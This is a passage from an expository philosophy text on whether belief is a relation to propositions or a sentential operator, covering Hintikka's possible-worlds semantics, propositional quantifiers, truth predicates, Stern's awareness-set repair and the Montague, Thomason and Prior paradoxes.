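| w3 | no | yes | w1, w2 | true | false |

Snow is white at both w1 and w2, the worlds compatible with Mary's beliefs, so she believes that snow is white. It is raining at w1 but not at w2, so she believes neither that it is raining nor that it is not. At w3 snow isn't white, but the worlds compatible with her beliefs are still w1 and w2, so at w3 she falsely believes that snow is white.

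Logicians usually add four axioms for belief, known by the labels K, D, 4 and 5:

> K: If B(if p then q) and B(p), then B(q).
>
> D: If B(p), then not B(not p).
>
> 4: If B(p), then B(B(p)).
>
> 5: If not B(p), then B(not B(p)).

The system KD45 consists of these axioms, ordinary propositional logic and a rule that lets us put B in front of anything we can prove. K and the rule together make Mary's beliefs closed under logic, which means she believes whatever follows from what she believes. D makes them consistent. Axioms 4 and 5 give her perfect introspection, which means she believes that she has each belief she has and that she lacks each one she lacks.

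Each axiom except K corresponds to a condition on which worlds are compatible with Mary's beliefs. K needs no condition, since if "if p then q" and p both hold at every compatible world, so does q. D requires at least one compatible world. The introspection axioms require that if one world is compatible with what Mary believes at another, the same worlds are compatible with her beliefs at both. The table meets these conditions. If we change the row for w2 so that w3 is also compatible with what Mary believes there, she no longer believes at w2 that snow is white. She still believes it at w1, but since w2 is compatible with her beliefs at w1, she doesn't believe at w1 that she believes it, and axiom 4 fails.

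On this semantics, Mary believes every logical truth, even those too long for anyone to read. A logical truth, such as "it is raining or it is not raining", holds at every world, and so at every world compatible with what she believes. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Mathematical truths also hold at every world, so Mary believes all of them too.

Tancredi and Sharvit (2022), in *Belief or consequences*, describe a different Mary, who has never come across real or imaginary numbers and who writes on a test that 2+2 = 1+4 and that 1+4 = 7. We can truly say that she believes that 2+2 = 7. But on Hintikka's analysis she also believes that i to the power i is a real number (where i is the square root of minus one), because this is a mathematical truth. Moreover, there is no possible world at which 1+4 = 7, so no world is compatible with everything she believes. Anything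 is then vacuously true at every compatible world, and the analysis implies that she believes everything. Axiom D avoids this result only by excluding such a believer.

Tancredi and Sharvit propose an analysis without possible worlds. Roughly, "Mary believes that p" is true if the person assessing the report can infer p by supposing that some of Mary's beliefs are true. The assessor may also use their own beliefs as premises. Mary wrote that 2+2 = 1+4, and the assessor knows that 1+4 = 5, so we can also report that she believes that 2+2 = 5. The rules of inference are restricted, so the assessor can't infer claims about imaginary numbers from what she wrote.

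Prior's analysis doesn't imply logical omniscience. His claim is only that "believes that" takes a sentence, and he denied that necessarily equivalent sentences say the same thing. The relational reading has the same problem with Goldbach's conjecture if propositions are sets of possible worlds. The problem comes from using possible worlds to distinguish beliefs, and it arises on either reading.

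### Whether sets of worlds are propositions again

We can restate Hintikka's condition using sets. Let M be the set of worlds compatible with what Mary believes, and S the set of worlds where snow is white. Mary believes that snow is white if and only if every member of M is a member of S. But S is what some defenders of the relational reading call the proposition that snow is white. S also seems to fit the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of a proposition, since many people can have beliefs with S as their content, and we can call S true at the worlds it contains. So the operator reading seems to reintroduce propositions.

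The answer depends on which language we mean. In the language of belief reports, the operator B is followed by a sentence. That language has no names for sets of worlds and, so far, no quantifiers. Hintikka uses the quantifier "every world" only in the metalanguage, the theorist's language in which he describes when reports are true.

The word "not" shows why it matters to keep these languages apart. A theorist can say that "snow is not white" is true at exactly the worlds outside S. Nobody concludes from this that "not" is a predicate of sets, or that people who say that snow is not white are talking about a set. We can also state Hintikka's condition for B without mentioning sets, as we did at first, but we still have to mention worlds.

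A defender of the relational reading can reply with W. V. O. Quine's standard, that theorists have to accept the existence of whatever their best theory quantifies over. Quine himself called propositions "creatures of darkness", mainly because nobody could say precisely when two of them were the same, as Menzel (2023) recalls in *Pure Logic and Higher-order Metaphysics*. Sets of worlds avoid this problem, because two sets are the same if they have the same members. On this view, if Hintikka's condition tells us what it is to believe that snow is white, then belief relates Mary to a set of worlds, whatever the grammar of the report.

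A defender of the operator reading can answer that the worlds are a tool for working out which inferences are valid, and need not show us what beliefs are about. Jones adds that we can do our theorising in a language that has quantifiers into sentence position. We could then say that "Mary believes that snow is white" is true if and only if Mary believes that snow is white, without mentioning sets. Skiba says in *Higher-Order Metaphysics* that more and more philosophers of logic accept such quantifiers as legitimate and deny that they reduce to quantifiers over objects. *A Case For Higher-Order Metaphysics* (2024) adds that questions asked with these quantifiers can have different answers from the parallel questions about propositions as abstract objects. If so, a fact about sets of worlds, such as that there is only one set containing every world, need not tell us anything about what people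 believe.

The objection therefore fails as a claim about belief reports, because B takes a sentence whatever the theorist says about worlds. It has more force against people who use Hintikka's condition to explain what belief is, since they need to say what the worlds in their explanation are. Those who treat worlds only as a tool avoid that question, but they still have to explain what makes a belief report true.

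### What B cannot express without quantifiers

With B and a sentence about snow, we can say that Mary is wrong about snow:

> B(snow is white), and it is not the case that snow is white.

But this doesn't mean "Mary believes something false", which leaves open what she is wrong about. We can't express that sentence without quantifiers. Suppose, in the three-world example, that our language contains "it is raining" but no sentence about snow. At w3 Mary has a false belief. At w1 she has none, because w1 is compatible with everything she believes. A formula that meant "Mary believes something false" would therefore have to be true at w3 and false at w1.

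No formula built from "it is raining", "not", "and" and B can do this. It is raining at both w1 and w3. If formulas have the same truth value at w1 as at w3, so does any formula made from them with "not" and "and". A formula that begins with B also has the same truth value at w1 and w3, because its truth depends only on what holds at the worlds compatible with Mary's beliefs, and those are w1 and w2 at both w1 and w3.

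Adding a sentence about snow would let us report this particular mistake, but Mary might also be wrong about something for which we have no sentence. A long list joined by "or" would cover only the contents we had thought to include. We might instead write the pattern "B(p), and it is not the case that p" and allow any sentence in place of p. Jones objects that a different pattern of this kind gives us a collection of claims, not one general claim. We can't properly negate such a collection, and it doesn't cover contents that none of our sentences express.

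To say that Mary believes something false, we need the propositional quantifier:

> ∃p (B(p), and it is not the case that p)

According to Nicolai and Stern, semanticists usually interpret this quantifier as ranging, in effect, over sets of worlds. On that interpretation, the formula is true at w3, because S contains every world compatible with Mary's beliefs but not w3, and it is false at w1. This makes it harder for a defender of the operator reading to dismiss the sets as merely part of the theorist's description of the language, because the language of belief reports now has its own quantifier that, as usually interpreted, ranges over them.

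## General claims about what someone believes

"Mary believes something false" is one of many claims that combine belief with truth without giving the content of any belief. Another is the first premise of this argument:

> Everything Mary believes is true.
>
> Mary believes that it is raining.
>
> So it is raining.

The argument is valid, but the usual mixture of a belief operator and a truth predicate gives us no formula for its first premise. "Everything" applies to both belief and truth, so a single variable has to follow both B and T. If it holds the place of a sentence, we get:

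> ∀p (if B(p), then T(p))

Here T(p) is ill-formed, because T takes a name. If the variable holds the place of a name, we get:

> ∀x (if B(x), then T(x))

Now T(x) is fine but B(x) is not, because B takes a sentence. Nicolai and Stern call this the problem of cross-quantification.

Putting the p in quotation marks doesn't help, because T("p") would mean that a letter of the alphabet is true, whatever Mary believes.

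The problem can arise without the word "everything". Stern gives the example "If it is necessary that 2+2=4, then it is true". The last "it" seems to refer to something the speaker has already mentioned. But if "it is necessary that" is an operator, the speaker has used the sentence "2+2=4" without naming anything, so "it" has nothing to refer to. "Mary believes that snow is white, and it is true" has the same problem.

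Nicolai and Stern think such sentences are too common, in both ordinary speech and philosophy, for a theory to ignore. Halbach (2020), in *Modal Predicates*, thinks the problem may be less urgent for a theory of everyday language. He considers it serious in philosophy, because claims such as "whatever is known is true" are among the main things philosophers argue about.

### Two ways to derive the conclusion

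The problem disappears if belief and truth have the same grammar. If both are predicates, the argument runs as follows:

> ∀x (if B(m, x), then T(x))
>
> B(m, [it is raining])
>
> So T([it is raining])
>
> T([it is raining]) if and only if it is raining
>
> So it is raining

The first three lines use only first-order logic. We substitute the name "[it is raining]" for x and draw the consequence. Protin formalises an inference of this kind for Bealer's logic and stops at "it is true that A". To reach a conclusion about the weather, we also need the fourth line, an instance of a rule about truth: for any sentence A, T([A]) if and only if A. This rule is not part of first-order logic, so we have to add it. Applying it to every sentence leads to contradictions such as the liar paradox.

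If belief is an operator, the argument is shorter:

> ∀p (if B(p), then p)
>
> B(it is raining)
>
> So it is raining

We replace both occurrences of p with the sentence "it is raining". We don't need a truth predicate, because the second p already stands where a whole sentence goes. Adding an operator "it is true that" wouldn't help either, because it would only have to obey the rule that it is true that p if and only if p, and Stern points out that a double negation obeys that rule too.

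Stern calls the propositional quantifier a "surrogate of the truth predicate". In the version with predicates, we name what Mary believes and then use the truth rule to get from the name back to a sentence. In the version with operators, we do both in one step by replacing p with a sentence. However, propositional quantifiers lead to paradoxes of their own.

Nicolai and Stern lean towards predicates because first-order quantification is well understood, whereas most theories of propositional quantifiers rule out sentences that refer to themselves, which English contains. They add that good arguments for propositional quantifiers could outweigh these advantages.

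Stern also considers two ways of keeping the usual mixture. One is to add a relation of expressing:

> ∀x ∀p (if B(p) and x expresses that p, then T(x))

The other addition is a device that forms a name from any sentence, even when the sentence is only a variable, so that we can write T([p]). Stern objects that both additions are ad hoc. The objection is weaker against the name-forming device, since he suggests that the English word "that" might be one. But both formulas contain ∀p, and anyone who has that quantifier can already write "if B(p), then p", so the argument about rain doesn't need the truth predicate. The formula with "expresses" is also weaker than the original premise, because it covers only those of Mary's beliefs that something expresses.

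### Asserting each instance separately

A philosopher who wants neither propositions nor propositional quantifiers can try to avoid general claims by using a schema. They take the pattern "if Mary believes that A, then A" and assert every sentence we get by replacing A with a sentence. One of these is "if Mary believes that it is raining, then it is raining", which is all the argument about rain requires.

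As with the pattern that Jones criticised, the problem appears when someone disagrees. We could deny that everything Mary believes is true by denying one of the instances, for example by saying that Mary believes that it is raining and it is not raining. But we may not know which of her beliefs is false. Denying all the instances would be absurd, because we would be claiming, for every sentence A, that Mary believes that A and it is not the case that A. We would then have to deny both that it is raining and that it is not raining.

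Halbach adds that schemas are useless when a generalisation is part of a longer sentence. For example, the schema for "If everything Mary believes is true, she will pass the exam" would be "if (if Mary believes that A, then A), then she will pass the exam". If A is "snow is white", the part in brackets is true because snow is white, so the schema implies that Mary will pass the exam, however many false beliefs she has.

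Unknown beliefs are a further difficulty. A detective may be sure that Mary believes something about the theft that she has not told anyone, without knowing what it is. There is no instance for the detective to assert. Even a complete list of candidates may not help, as an example from Stern's chapter in *Modes of Truth* shows. Anne thinks that Euclidean geometry is incorrect, and infers that at least one of its axioms must be incorrect. She has not settled on a particular axiom, and may not even know them all. We can report her belief like this:

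> Anne believes that not all axioms of Euclidean geometry are true.

We can't replace this with a report that Anne rejects some particular axiom, because she may not reject any. We also can't say she believes that the axioms, written out and joined by "and", are not all correct. If there is an axiom she has never come across, that report attributes to her a thought she may not have had.

### What the truth predicate is for

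The word "true" often seems to add very little. Someone who says that it is true that snow is white could just as well say that snow is white. According to Quine, we still have the word because it lets us generalise. We accept "it is raining or it is not raining" and "snow is white or snow is not white", and we would like to accept all sentences of this form at once. The variables of first-order logic cannot stand in for whole sentences, so we talk about the sentences instead and say that they are all true. Nicolai and Stern say that philosophers widely accept this as one of the main uses of the truth predicate. With a propositional quantifier, we could write "∀p (p or not p)" instead.

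The truth predicate also lets us agree with claims we can't repeat. We can say that what Francis said on Sunday is true even if we have forgotten what he said, or never heard it. According to Nicolai and Stern, Hartry Field argued that the predicate can do this only if a sentence and the claim that it is true are interchangeable, at least outside opaque contexts. Julien Murzi and Lorenzo Rossi argue instead that two weaker rules are enough to express agreement and disagreement. One lets us infer A from the claim that "A" is true, and the other lets us infer that "A" is not true from not-A.

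The argument about rain gives them some support, since it uses only the step from "it is true that it is raining" to "it is raining". Their other rule lets us show that Mary is mistaken. If she believes that it is raining when it is not, then that belief is not true, so not everything she believes is true. But to check Mary's beliefs one by one and conclude that all of them are true, we also need to go from "it is raining" to "it is true that it is raining", and neither rule allows this.

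Frank Ramsey's redundancy theory of truth, from the 1920s, goes further and removes the truth predicate from the logical form of these claims. "Everything Mary believes is true" becomes "for every p, if Mary believes that p, then p". This is hard to read aloud because English has no obvious word to replace the last p. In 1975, Dorothy Grover, Joseph Camp and Nuel Belnap suggested using "it is true". On their prosentential theory, this phrase is a prosentence, which stands in for a whole sentence as a pronoun such as "she" stands in for a name. In "For everything Mary believes, it is true", the words "it is true" work together as a variable in sentence position, so "it" does not refer to a proposition and "is true" does not describe one.

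Stern thinks sentences such as "Goldbach's conjecture is true" pose a serious problem for prosentential theories of truth, because the sentence contains a name and "is true" has no earlier sentence to refer back to. A defender could rewrite it as "for some p, Goldbach's conjecture is that p, and p", which even someone who doesn't know what Goldbach conjectured could accept. But Stern doubts that English really has such quantifiers and variables. His doubt counts against the prosentential theory as an account of English, but not against a philosopher who introduces ∀p as new notation and explains how to reason with it.

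### Whether propositional quantifiers bring in objects

Quine, who allowed only first-order quantifiers, would not accept that the new notation avoids commitment to propositions. On his view, anyone who writes "for some p" is treating sentences as names and must say what they name.

The variable p cannot range over just the two truth values. If it did, "It is raining" and "snow is white" would have the same value whenever both were true, and Mary could not believe one without believing the other. The values of p therefore have to differ at least as finely as Mary's beliefs do. For Quine, that makes them propositions, even if this is not obvious from the notation. Trueman acknowledges that the operator reading quantifies into an opaque context here, whereas the relational reading quantifies over propositions in the ordinary way.

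A substitutional quantifier would avoid this result. On that interpretation, "for some p, Mary believes that p" is true if some sentence makes "Mary believes that ..." true when we put it in the gap. Crawford quotes Stephen Schiffer's view that only quantification over objects carries a commitment to what it ranges over. Substitutional quantifiers also improve on the schematic option, because we can negate them and use them inside longer sentences. But they cover only beliefs that the available sentences can express. If we may substitute only English sentences, "Mary believes something that no English sentence expresses" is automatically false, because any sentence we put in the gap is itself English. Yet it could easily be true, for example if Mary is thinking about a colour or a smell for which English has no words.

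Prior and Trueman instead treat quantification into sentence position as its own kind of quantification, neither over objects nor about sentences. On their view, we understand "for every p, if Mary believes that p, then p" by using sentences in place of p, without having to treat those sentences as names. If they are right, it is a mistake to ask which objects p ranges over, just as it is a mistake to ask which object "not" stands for.

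Timothy Williamson argues for higher-order quantifiers, whose variables take the place of predicates or sentences. His argument, which Nicolai and Stern summarise, starts from claims about absolutely everything, such as "everything is identical to itself". The standard way to interpret a quantifier is to specify a set of objects for it to range over. But in standard set theory no set contains everything, so this interpretation always leaves something out. Advocates of higher-order quantifiers say we need them to interpret such claims faithfully.

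They also use a version of Cantor's theorem to argue that these quantifiers can't be understood as first-order quantifiers. Suppose each condition that objects can meet were matched with a different object. One such condition is that an object doesn't meet the condition it is matched with. The object matched with this condition would meet it if and only if it didn't, which is a contradiction. So there are more conditions than objects, and quantifying over all conditions is not quantifying over objects.

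If this argument works, Quine was wrong to hold that all legitimate quantification is over objects. But the argument is about quantifiers whose variables take the place of predicates. To extend it to ∀p, we must also assume something about how finely contents differ, for example that the belief that everything meets one condition is always different from the belief that everything meets another. Someone who takes contents to be sets of possible worlds would reject that assumption.

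Halbach gives a reason to doubt that the notation can settle whether belief is a relation or an operator. Unless someone specifies what the formulas mean, we can read propositional variables as a second style of first-order variable and operators as predicates that combine with them. On that reading, the p after "then" in "∀p (if B(p), then p)" would have to be short for something like "p is true", and belief would again be a relation to propositions, only written differently.

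A defender of the operator reading can answer that the translation works equally well in the other direction. If we can read every p as standing for an object, we can also read talk of propositions as a roundabout way of generalising into sentence position. The translation therefore doesn't show which of the two is basic. The dispute is over whether a person could understand ∀p without already understanding talk of propositions. Trueman argues that we need sentences to give the contents of propositions in the first place, which suggests that a person could. His argument doesn't rule out that the quantifier commits us to something other than objects.

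### Believing and believing true

There is also a hybrid that uses only first-order quantifiers and still treats belief as an operator. Saul Kripke and William Reinhardt suggested a version for necessity, which Halbach and Welch, in *Necessities and necessary truths*, later developed. They keep truth as a predicate and read "x is necessary" as "it is necessary that x is true". According to *Necessities and Necessary Truths. Proof-Theoretically* (2015), they showed that this translation preserves truth, so that the operator approach can recover what a necessity predicate could express. Applied to belief, the idea is to define "Mary believes x" as "Mary believes that x is true":

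> ∀x (if B(T(x)), then T(x))

This formula is grammatical because the variable x always follows the truth predicate and B always comes before a complete sentence, T(x). The hybrid also avoids what Halbach calls the category problem. If belief and truth are both predicates, the things people believe must be the same kind of thing as the things that are true. A philosopher who holds that people believe propositions but that only sentences are true would have to call "everything Mary believes is true" false, even if Mary never makes a mistake. In the hybrid, only truth applies to objects, so belief has no objects of its own that could differ in kind from the things that are true.

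But the argument about rain is no longer valid as it stands. Its second premise is that Mary believes that it is raining. To use the new first premise, we need the claim that Mary believes that the sentence "it is raining" is true, so we have to add a step from believing something to believing that the sentence expressing it is true.

In Hintikka's semantics the step seems to need no extra assumption. At any world, "it is raining" is true if and only if it is raining there. So the two claims hold at the same worlds, and if one of them holds at every world compatible with Mary's beliefs, so does the other. In *Belief, Truth, and Ways of Believing*, his chapter in Nicolai and Stern's volume, Stern calls this equivalence the "Original Sin" of possible-worlds semantics and tests it on several imaginary believers.

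Stern sets aside the case of Xaver, who believes that Bavaria is beautiful but has no concept of truth, and so can't believe that "Bavaria is beautiful" is true. He says that a theory of beliefs about truth can limit itself to people who have the concept, and that we can sometimes use "true" to report the beliefs of people who don't. The case is a bigger problem for the hybrid definition than for Stern's own project. If Xaver believes nothing to be true, then no x satisfies B(T(x)), and "everything Xaver believes is true" holds vacuously, even if his belief about Bavaria is false. To avoid this, a defender of the definition must accept that "Xaver believes that the sentence is true" can be a correct report about someone who has no concept of truth.

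Clara is in the same position as Lois Lane. She believes that "Superman is strong" is true but does not believe that "Clark Kent is strong" is true. If a name contributes only the person it stands for to a belief report, then Clara believes that Clark Kent is strong, because he is the man she believes to be strong. She would then have this belief without believing that the sentence "Clark Kent is strong" is true. Philosophers who think that belief reports depend on more than the person named will deny that she has the belief, so they will not count her case as a counterexample.

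The equivalence can also fail in the other direction. Max's friend Philip, a mathematical genius, has told him that Goldbach's conjecture is true. Max trusts Philip completely but has no idea what the conjecture states, and he does not believe that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Under the hybrid definition, he nevertheless believes Goldbach's conjecture. Stern thinks this case does not depend on any particular theory of belief reports. The case also invalidates the inference from Mary's belief in Goldbach's conjecture to her belief that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

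Field would reply that Max is not using "true" in the relevant sense, since a person can apply the word in that sense only to what he at least partly understands. Stern accepts that "true" has this use, but he wants a semantics that can also describe Max.

### Stern's repair

Stern keeps Hintikka's semantics, but he lets the set of worlds compatible with a person's beliefs depend on which sentences the report describes as true. He also gives each believer an awareness set, the sentences whose content the believer knows. We use the believer's ordinary set of worlds if the report doesn't mention truth, or if it says that the person believes a sentence to be true and that sentence is in the awareness set. If the sentence is not in the awareness set, we use a different set of worlds, which may vary from sentence to sentence.

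For Clara, two worlds are enough to show how this works. At world u the man called both Superman and Clark Kent is strong, and at world v he is not. Clara's ordinary beliefs are compatible only with u. "Superman is strong" is in her awareness set and "Clark Kent is strong" is not, and for the sentence about Clark Kent we consult both worlds:

| Report | Worlds we consult | Is the report true? |
|---|---|---|
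| Clara believes that Clark Kent is strong | u | yes |
| Clara believes that "Superman is strong" is true | u | yes |
| Clara believes that "Clark Kent is strong" is true | u, v | no |

The sentence about Clark Kent is still true at exactly the worlds where he is strong, but different worlds now count when we ask whether Clara believes it true. Under Stern's semantics, we need not accept the first row. If neither sentence is in Clara's awareness set, we can say that she believes "Superman is strong" to be true but does not believe, in the ordinary way, that Clark Kent is strong.

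Stern says the repair handles Max too. Max does not know what "Goldbach's conjecture" stands for, so we should consult different worlds when we ask whether he believes it true. Stern admits that the awareness set should contain names rather than sentences here, since Max may understand the sentence about even numbers without knowing that "Goldbach's conjecture" names it. He sketches a version of the semantics that makes this change.

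The case of Max raises a deeper problem, which follows from logical omniscience, a limitation that Stern discusses near the end of the chapter. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, it holds at every world, so whichever worlds we consult, the semantics implies that Max believes that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is false, it is false at every world. Stern requires at least one world to be compatible with a person's beliefs, so Max could not then believe that the conjecture is true. Either way, believing the conjecture and believing it true coincide, so the semantics cannot describe the case that Stern considers his clearest.

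One alternative he sketches adds a condition on how the believer represents a content. On this version, Max believes a claim only if it holds at the compatible worlds and the sentence expressing it is among the representations available to him. If the conjecture is true, Max can believe that it is true without believing the claim about even numbers. If the conjecture is false, he still can't believe it, because it isn't true at any compatible world.

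Another option is to let "Goldbach's conjecture" stand for different sentences at different worlds, as a description such as "the conjecture Philip mentioned" might. Max could then believe that the conjecture is true, because the name would stand for some true sentence at each world compatible with his beliefs. Stern objects that most philosophers think a proper name stands for the same thing at every world.

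The repair also blocks some ordinary inferences. From "Clara believes that A" we can't always infer "Clara believes that A or C" if C contains the word "true", because adding C can change which worlds are relevant. For the same reason, Clara can believe that Clark Kent is strong and believe that "Clark Kent is strong" is not true, without believing both together. That describes her confusion well. But people can usually draw simple logical consequences from what they believe, and Stern concedes that his semantics blocks too many of these inferences. He suggests that the conversation around a report, and not just the sentences in it, may have to determine the relevant worlds.

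The repair supplies the missing step in the argument about rain, provided that "it is raining" is in Mary's awareness set. Her belief that it is raining then implies that she believes "it is raining" is true, and the rest of the derivation follows. The two uniform treatments need no such premise about Mary's knowledge of our sentences. Stern himself relies on the hybrid definition at one point. He wants to express "Not everything Boris believes is true" in a language where belief is an operator, so he assumes that some reduction of Kripke's kind will provide the belief predicate he needs. By the standard of his own examples, the resulting formula means that not everything Boris believes to be true is true. If Boris is like Xaver, that formula can be false even when Boris has a false belief.

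## Paradoxes for belief predicates and belief operators

Treating belief and truth as predicates gives "everything Mary believes is true" a simple form in first-order logic. But predicates apply to names, and if the names stand for sentences, some sentences will be about themselves. One example is "Mary does not know this sentence". If she knew it, it would be true, because nobody knows a falsehood, and so she wouldn't know it. She therefore doesn't know it, which proves the sentence. But if Mary can follow this proof, she does know it.

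It is tempting to blame the word "this", but we can build such a sentence without it. Take any open sentence, such as "x is short", and replace the variable with a quotation of the whole open sentence. Call the result its self-application. The self-application of "x is short" is "'x is short' is short". Now take this open sentence:

> Mary does not know the self-application of x.

Its self-application is:

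> Mary does not know the self-application of "Mary does not know the self-application of x".

We can call this second sentence d. It is about the self-application of the quoted words, which is d itself. So d is true if and only if Mary does not know d.

Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic is enough for this construction. If we give every expression a number, numerals can serve as names of sentences, and forming a self-application becomes a calculation. The diagonal lemma, as Stern states it, says that if a theory includes elementary arithmetic, then for each open sentence F(x) with one variable there is a sentence S that the theory proves equivalent to the claim that F(x) holds of S. So if we add a knowledge predicate to such a theory, we get d as well.

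### Montague's contradiction

In 1963 the logician Richard Montague showed that two plausible principles about knowledge then lead to a contradiction. Let [A] be a name of the sentence A, rather than of a proposition as before, and let K(x) mean "Mary knows x", where Mary is an ideal reasoner. The principles are:

> Factivity: If K([A]), then A.
>
> Proof rule: Once we have proved A, we may infer K([A]).

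The derivation takes six lines:

> 1. d if and only if not K([d]). (diagonal lemma)
>
> 2. If K([d]), then d. (factivity)
>
> 3. If K([d]), then not K([d]). (from 1 and 2)
>
> 4. Not K([d]). (from 3)
>
> 5. d. (from 1 and 4)
>
> 6. K([d]). (from 5, by the proof rule)

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. Alfred Tarski had already shown that no predicate can satisfy "K([A]) if and only if A" for every sentence A. We wouldn't expect knowledge to satisfy that principle, since there are truths Mary doesn't know. Montague kept "if K([A]), then A" but replaced the converse with a rule that lets us infer K([A]) only when we have proved A. This rule is much more plausible for an ideal knower.

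### Thomason's result for belief

Belief isn't factive, so Montague's derivation doesn't apply to it directly. But in 1980 Richmond Thomason found a similar result for belief. Suppose that Mary's beliefs are closed under logic, that whenever she believes a sentence she believes that she believes it, and that she believes elementary arithmetic. Suppose also that she trusts her own beliefs, so that for each sentence A she believes "if I believe A, then A". With B(x) for "Mary believes x", and d now equivalent to "Mary does not believe d", we can reason as follows:

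> 1. B([d if and only if not B([d])]). (she believes what arithmetic proves)
>
> 2. B([if B([d]), then d]). (she trusts her beliefs)
>
> 3. B([not B([d])]). (from 1 and 2, by closure)
>
> 4. B([d]). (from 1 and 3, by closure)
>
> 5. B([B([d])]). (from 4, by positive introspection)
>
> 6. B([B([d]) and not B([d])]). (from 3 and 5, by closure)

Mary believes a contradiction, and by closure she believes everything else too. Our theory about her contains no contradiction until we add the assumption that her beliefs are consistent.

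The same principles are consistent when belief is an operator. KD45 includes closure and positive introspection, and it implies that Mary believes that if she believes that p, then p. All of these principles hold in the earlier example with three worlds, where Mary's beliefs are consistent. Only w1 and w2 are compatible with what she believes. Whatever she believes is true at both, so "if Mary believes that p, then p" is true at both. Montague's two principles are also consistent when K is an operator, because both hold if K is read as double negation.

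The operator version is consistent because it lacks d. Constructing d requires an expression with a gap for a name, but "Mary knows that ..." has a gap for a sentence. We could add d as a sentence letter with the axiom "d if and only if Mary does not know that d", and the contradiction would return. But we need not accept the axiom, and in possible-worlds models of knowledge no set of worlds could be d's content. If d were false at some world, Mary would know that d there, which would make d true there. If d were true at every world, she would know that d at every world, which would make d false.

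Some logicians do want to be able to express such sentences. Holliday and Pacuit introduce a modal logic that captures the reasoning from "Ann does not believe this sentence is true" to an inconsistency. They argue that the same reasoning underlies both the belief version of Montague's paradox and the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox, a two-person relative of Russell's paradox that matters to the foundations of game theory.

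### Believers who are not ideal

*A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (Cross 2001) asserts a result similar to Thomason's without assuming that belief is closed under logic or ideal in any other way. The result could therefore apply to real people, who don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. According to a correction added to the abstract, the formulations of four lemmas and one theorem contain technical mistakes, and an erratum is available on Cross's website. The correction does not withdraw the result, but the published statements of those lemmas and that theorem are unreliable.

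There is also reason to doubt that weak reasoning offers much protection, at least for knowledge. Even if Mary draws no conclusions, we can define a predicate for whatever follows from things she knows. This predicate is factive, since what follows from truths is true. Some sentence e is equivalent to "e does not follow from things Mary knows". The first five lines of Montague's derivation, with the new predicate in place of K, prove e. If Mary knows the premises of that proof, then e follows from things she knows, even if she never notices, and the contradiction returns.

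Another response questions the assumption that Mary has a single, fixed set of beliefs. *Languages with Self-Reference II* argues that considering reasoning as it unfolds in real time reveals features of belief that the idealised picture hides, chiefly that an agent's beliefs may change. Mary might notice that she does not believe d, come to believe d for that very reason, and then have to give up her earlier observation. Lines 3 and 5 of Thomason's derivation would then describe her at different times. This seems a realistic account of what puzzling over d is like. But it does not help with a sentence equivalent to "Mary never knows this sentence", because factivity and the proof rule are just as plausible for "Mary knows x at some time".

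### Prior's theorem

A belief operator without quantifiers avoids these results, but it cannot express "everything Mary believes is true". Adding the quantifier ∀p brings back a relative of the liar paradox, which Prior described in *On a family of paradoxes* (1960). Suppose that at noon Mary thinks that everything she thinks at noon is false. Prior proved that at noon she then thinks something true and something false.

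Let Q stand for "Mary thinks at noon that", and let F be short for "everything Mary thinks at noon is false":

> ∀p (if Q(p), then not p)

The proof is:

> 1. Q(F). (assumption)
>
> 2. If F, then: if Q(F), then not F. (universal instantiation)
>
> 3. If F, then not F. (from 1 and 2)
>
> 4. Not F. (from 3)
>
> 5. ∃p (Q(p) and p). (from 4)
>
> 6. ∃p (Q(p) and not p). (from 1 and 4)

Universal instantiation lets us replace p with any sentence in a claim that holds for every p. Line 2 replaces p with F itself. Line 5 follows because "not F" means that not everything Mary thinks at noon is false. Line 6 follows because she thinks F and F is false. This last step is existential generalisation, which is universal instantiation in another form.

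The proof uses no truth predicate or diagonal lemma, and Andrew Bacon points out in his chapter of Nicolai and Stern's volume that it assumes nothing about Q. The theorem is unsurprising if Q means "it is not the case that". It is also unsurprising for believers of Hintikka's kind, who believe every logical truth and so always believe something true. But it is surprising for thoughts at a particular moment. It seems that Mary could think at noon that everything she thinks at noon is false, and think nothing else. According to the theorem, she would also have to think something true and something false at noon, and since nothing is both, she would have at least two thoughts.

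Prior's theorem is not about any language, so it doesn't help to say, as philosophers sometimes do about the liar paradox, that a language can't express its own notion of truth but a richer one can. As Bacon puts it for the parallel case of speech, if Simon says that he is saying nothing true, he must also say something else, whether he speaks English or Russian or plays charades.

Prior accepted the theorem and concluded that Simon does not succeed in saying anything. This is tolerable for speech, since people sometimes utter a meaningful sentence without saying anything with it, as when someone says "that dog looks funny" while pointing at nothing. It is less tolerable for trying to say something, because if Simon utters "I am not trying to say anything true", the theorem implies that he either isn't even trying to say so or is trying to say two things.

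An example from Nicholas Asher, which Stern discusses, makes the response look worse. Prior thinks that either everything he is now thinking is false or everything Tarski will think in the next instant is false, but not both. If Tarski then thinks only that 2+2=5, there is no problem. If Tarski thinks only that snow is white, Prior's thought is true if and only if it is false. So whether Prior can have this thought and no other would depend on what Tarski thinks a moment later. It would be just as strange if Prior's thought prevented Tarski from thinking only that snow is white.

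### Ranking languages and propositions

The oldest way to avoid the paradoxes is to rank languages or propositions. Tarski's languages form a hierarchy in which each truth predicate applies only to sentences of lower languages, and we can rank knowledge predicates in the same way. The sentence d then can't arise, because no sentence contains a predicate that applies to the sentence itself. *A syntactical approach to modality* (1992) similarly stratifies the names of sentences, so the language lacks the self-reference that Montague's proof requires.

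Bertrand Russell had the corresponding idea for propositional quantifiers. He held that a proposition about all propositions of some kind can't be one of the propositions it is about, so there must be many quantifiers, ∀₁, ∀₂ and so on, each with a limited range. If Mary thinks that everything₁ she thinks is false, her thought belongs to a higher level, so we can't put F in place of p, and line 2 of Prior's proof fails. She thinks nothing at level 1 and one thing at level 2.

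In a hierarchy of belief predicates, nobody can talk about everything Mary believes. Each general claim covers only the beliefs below some level, and people do not choose levels when they speak. Saul Kripke objected to Tarski's hierarchy with the sentence "All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false". Anyone can understand it without knowing what Nixon said or how high his own generalisations reached. Levels also cannot be assigned consistently if Mary thinks that everything Tom thinks is false and Tom thinks the same about her, because each thought would have to rank above the other. Yet there need not be any paradox, since one of them may be right.

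### Using the principles only for safe sentences

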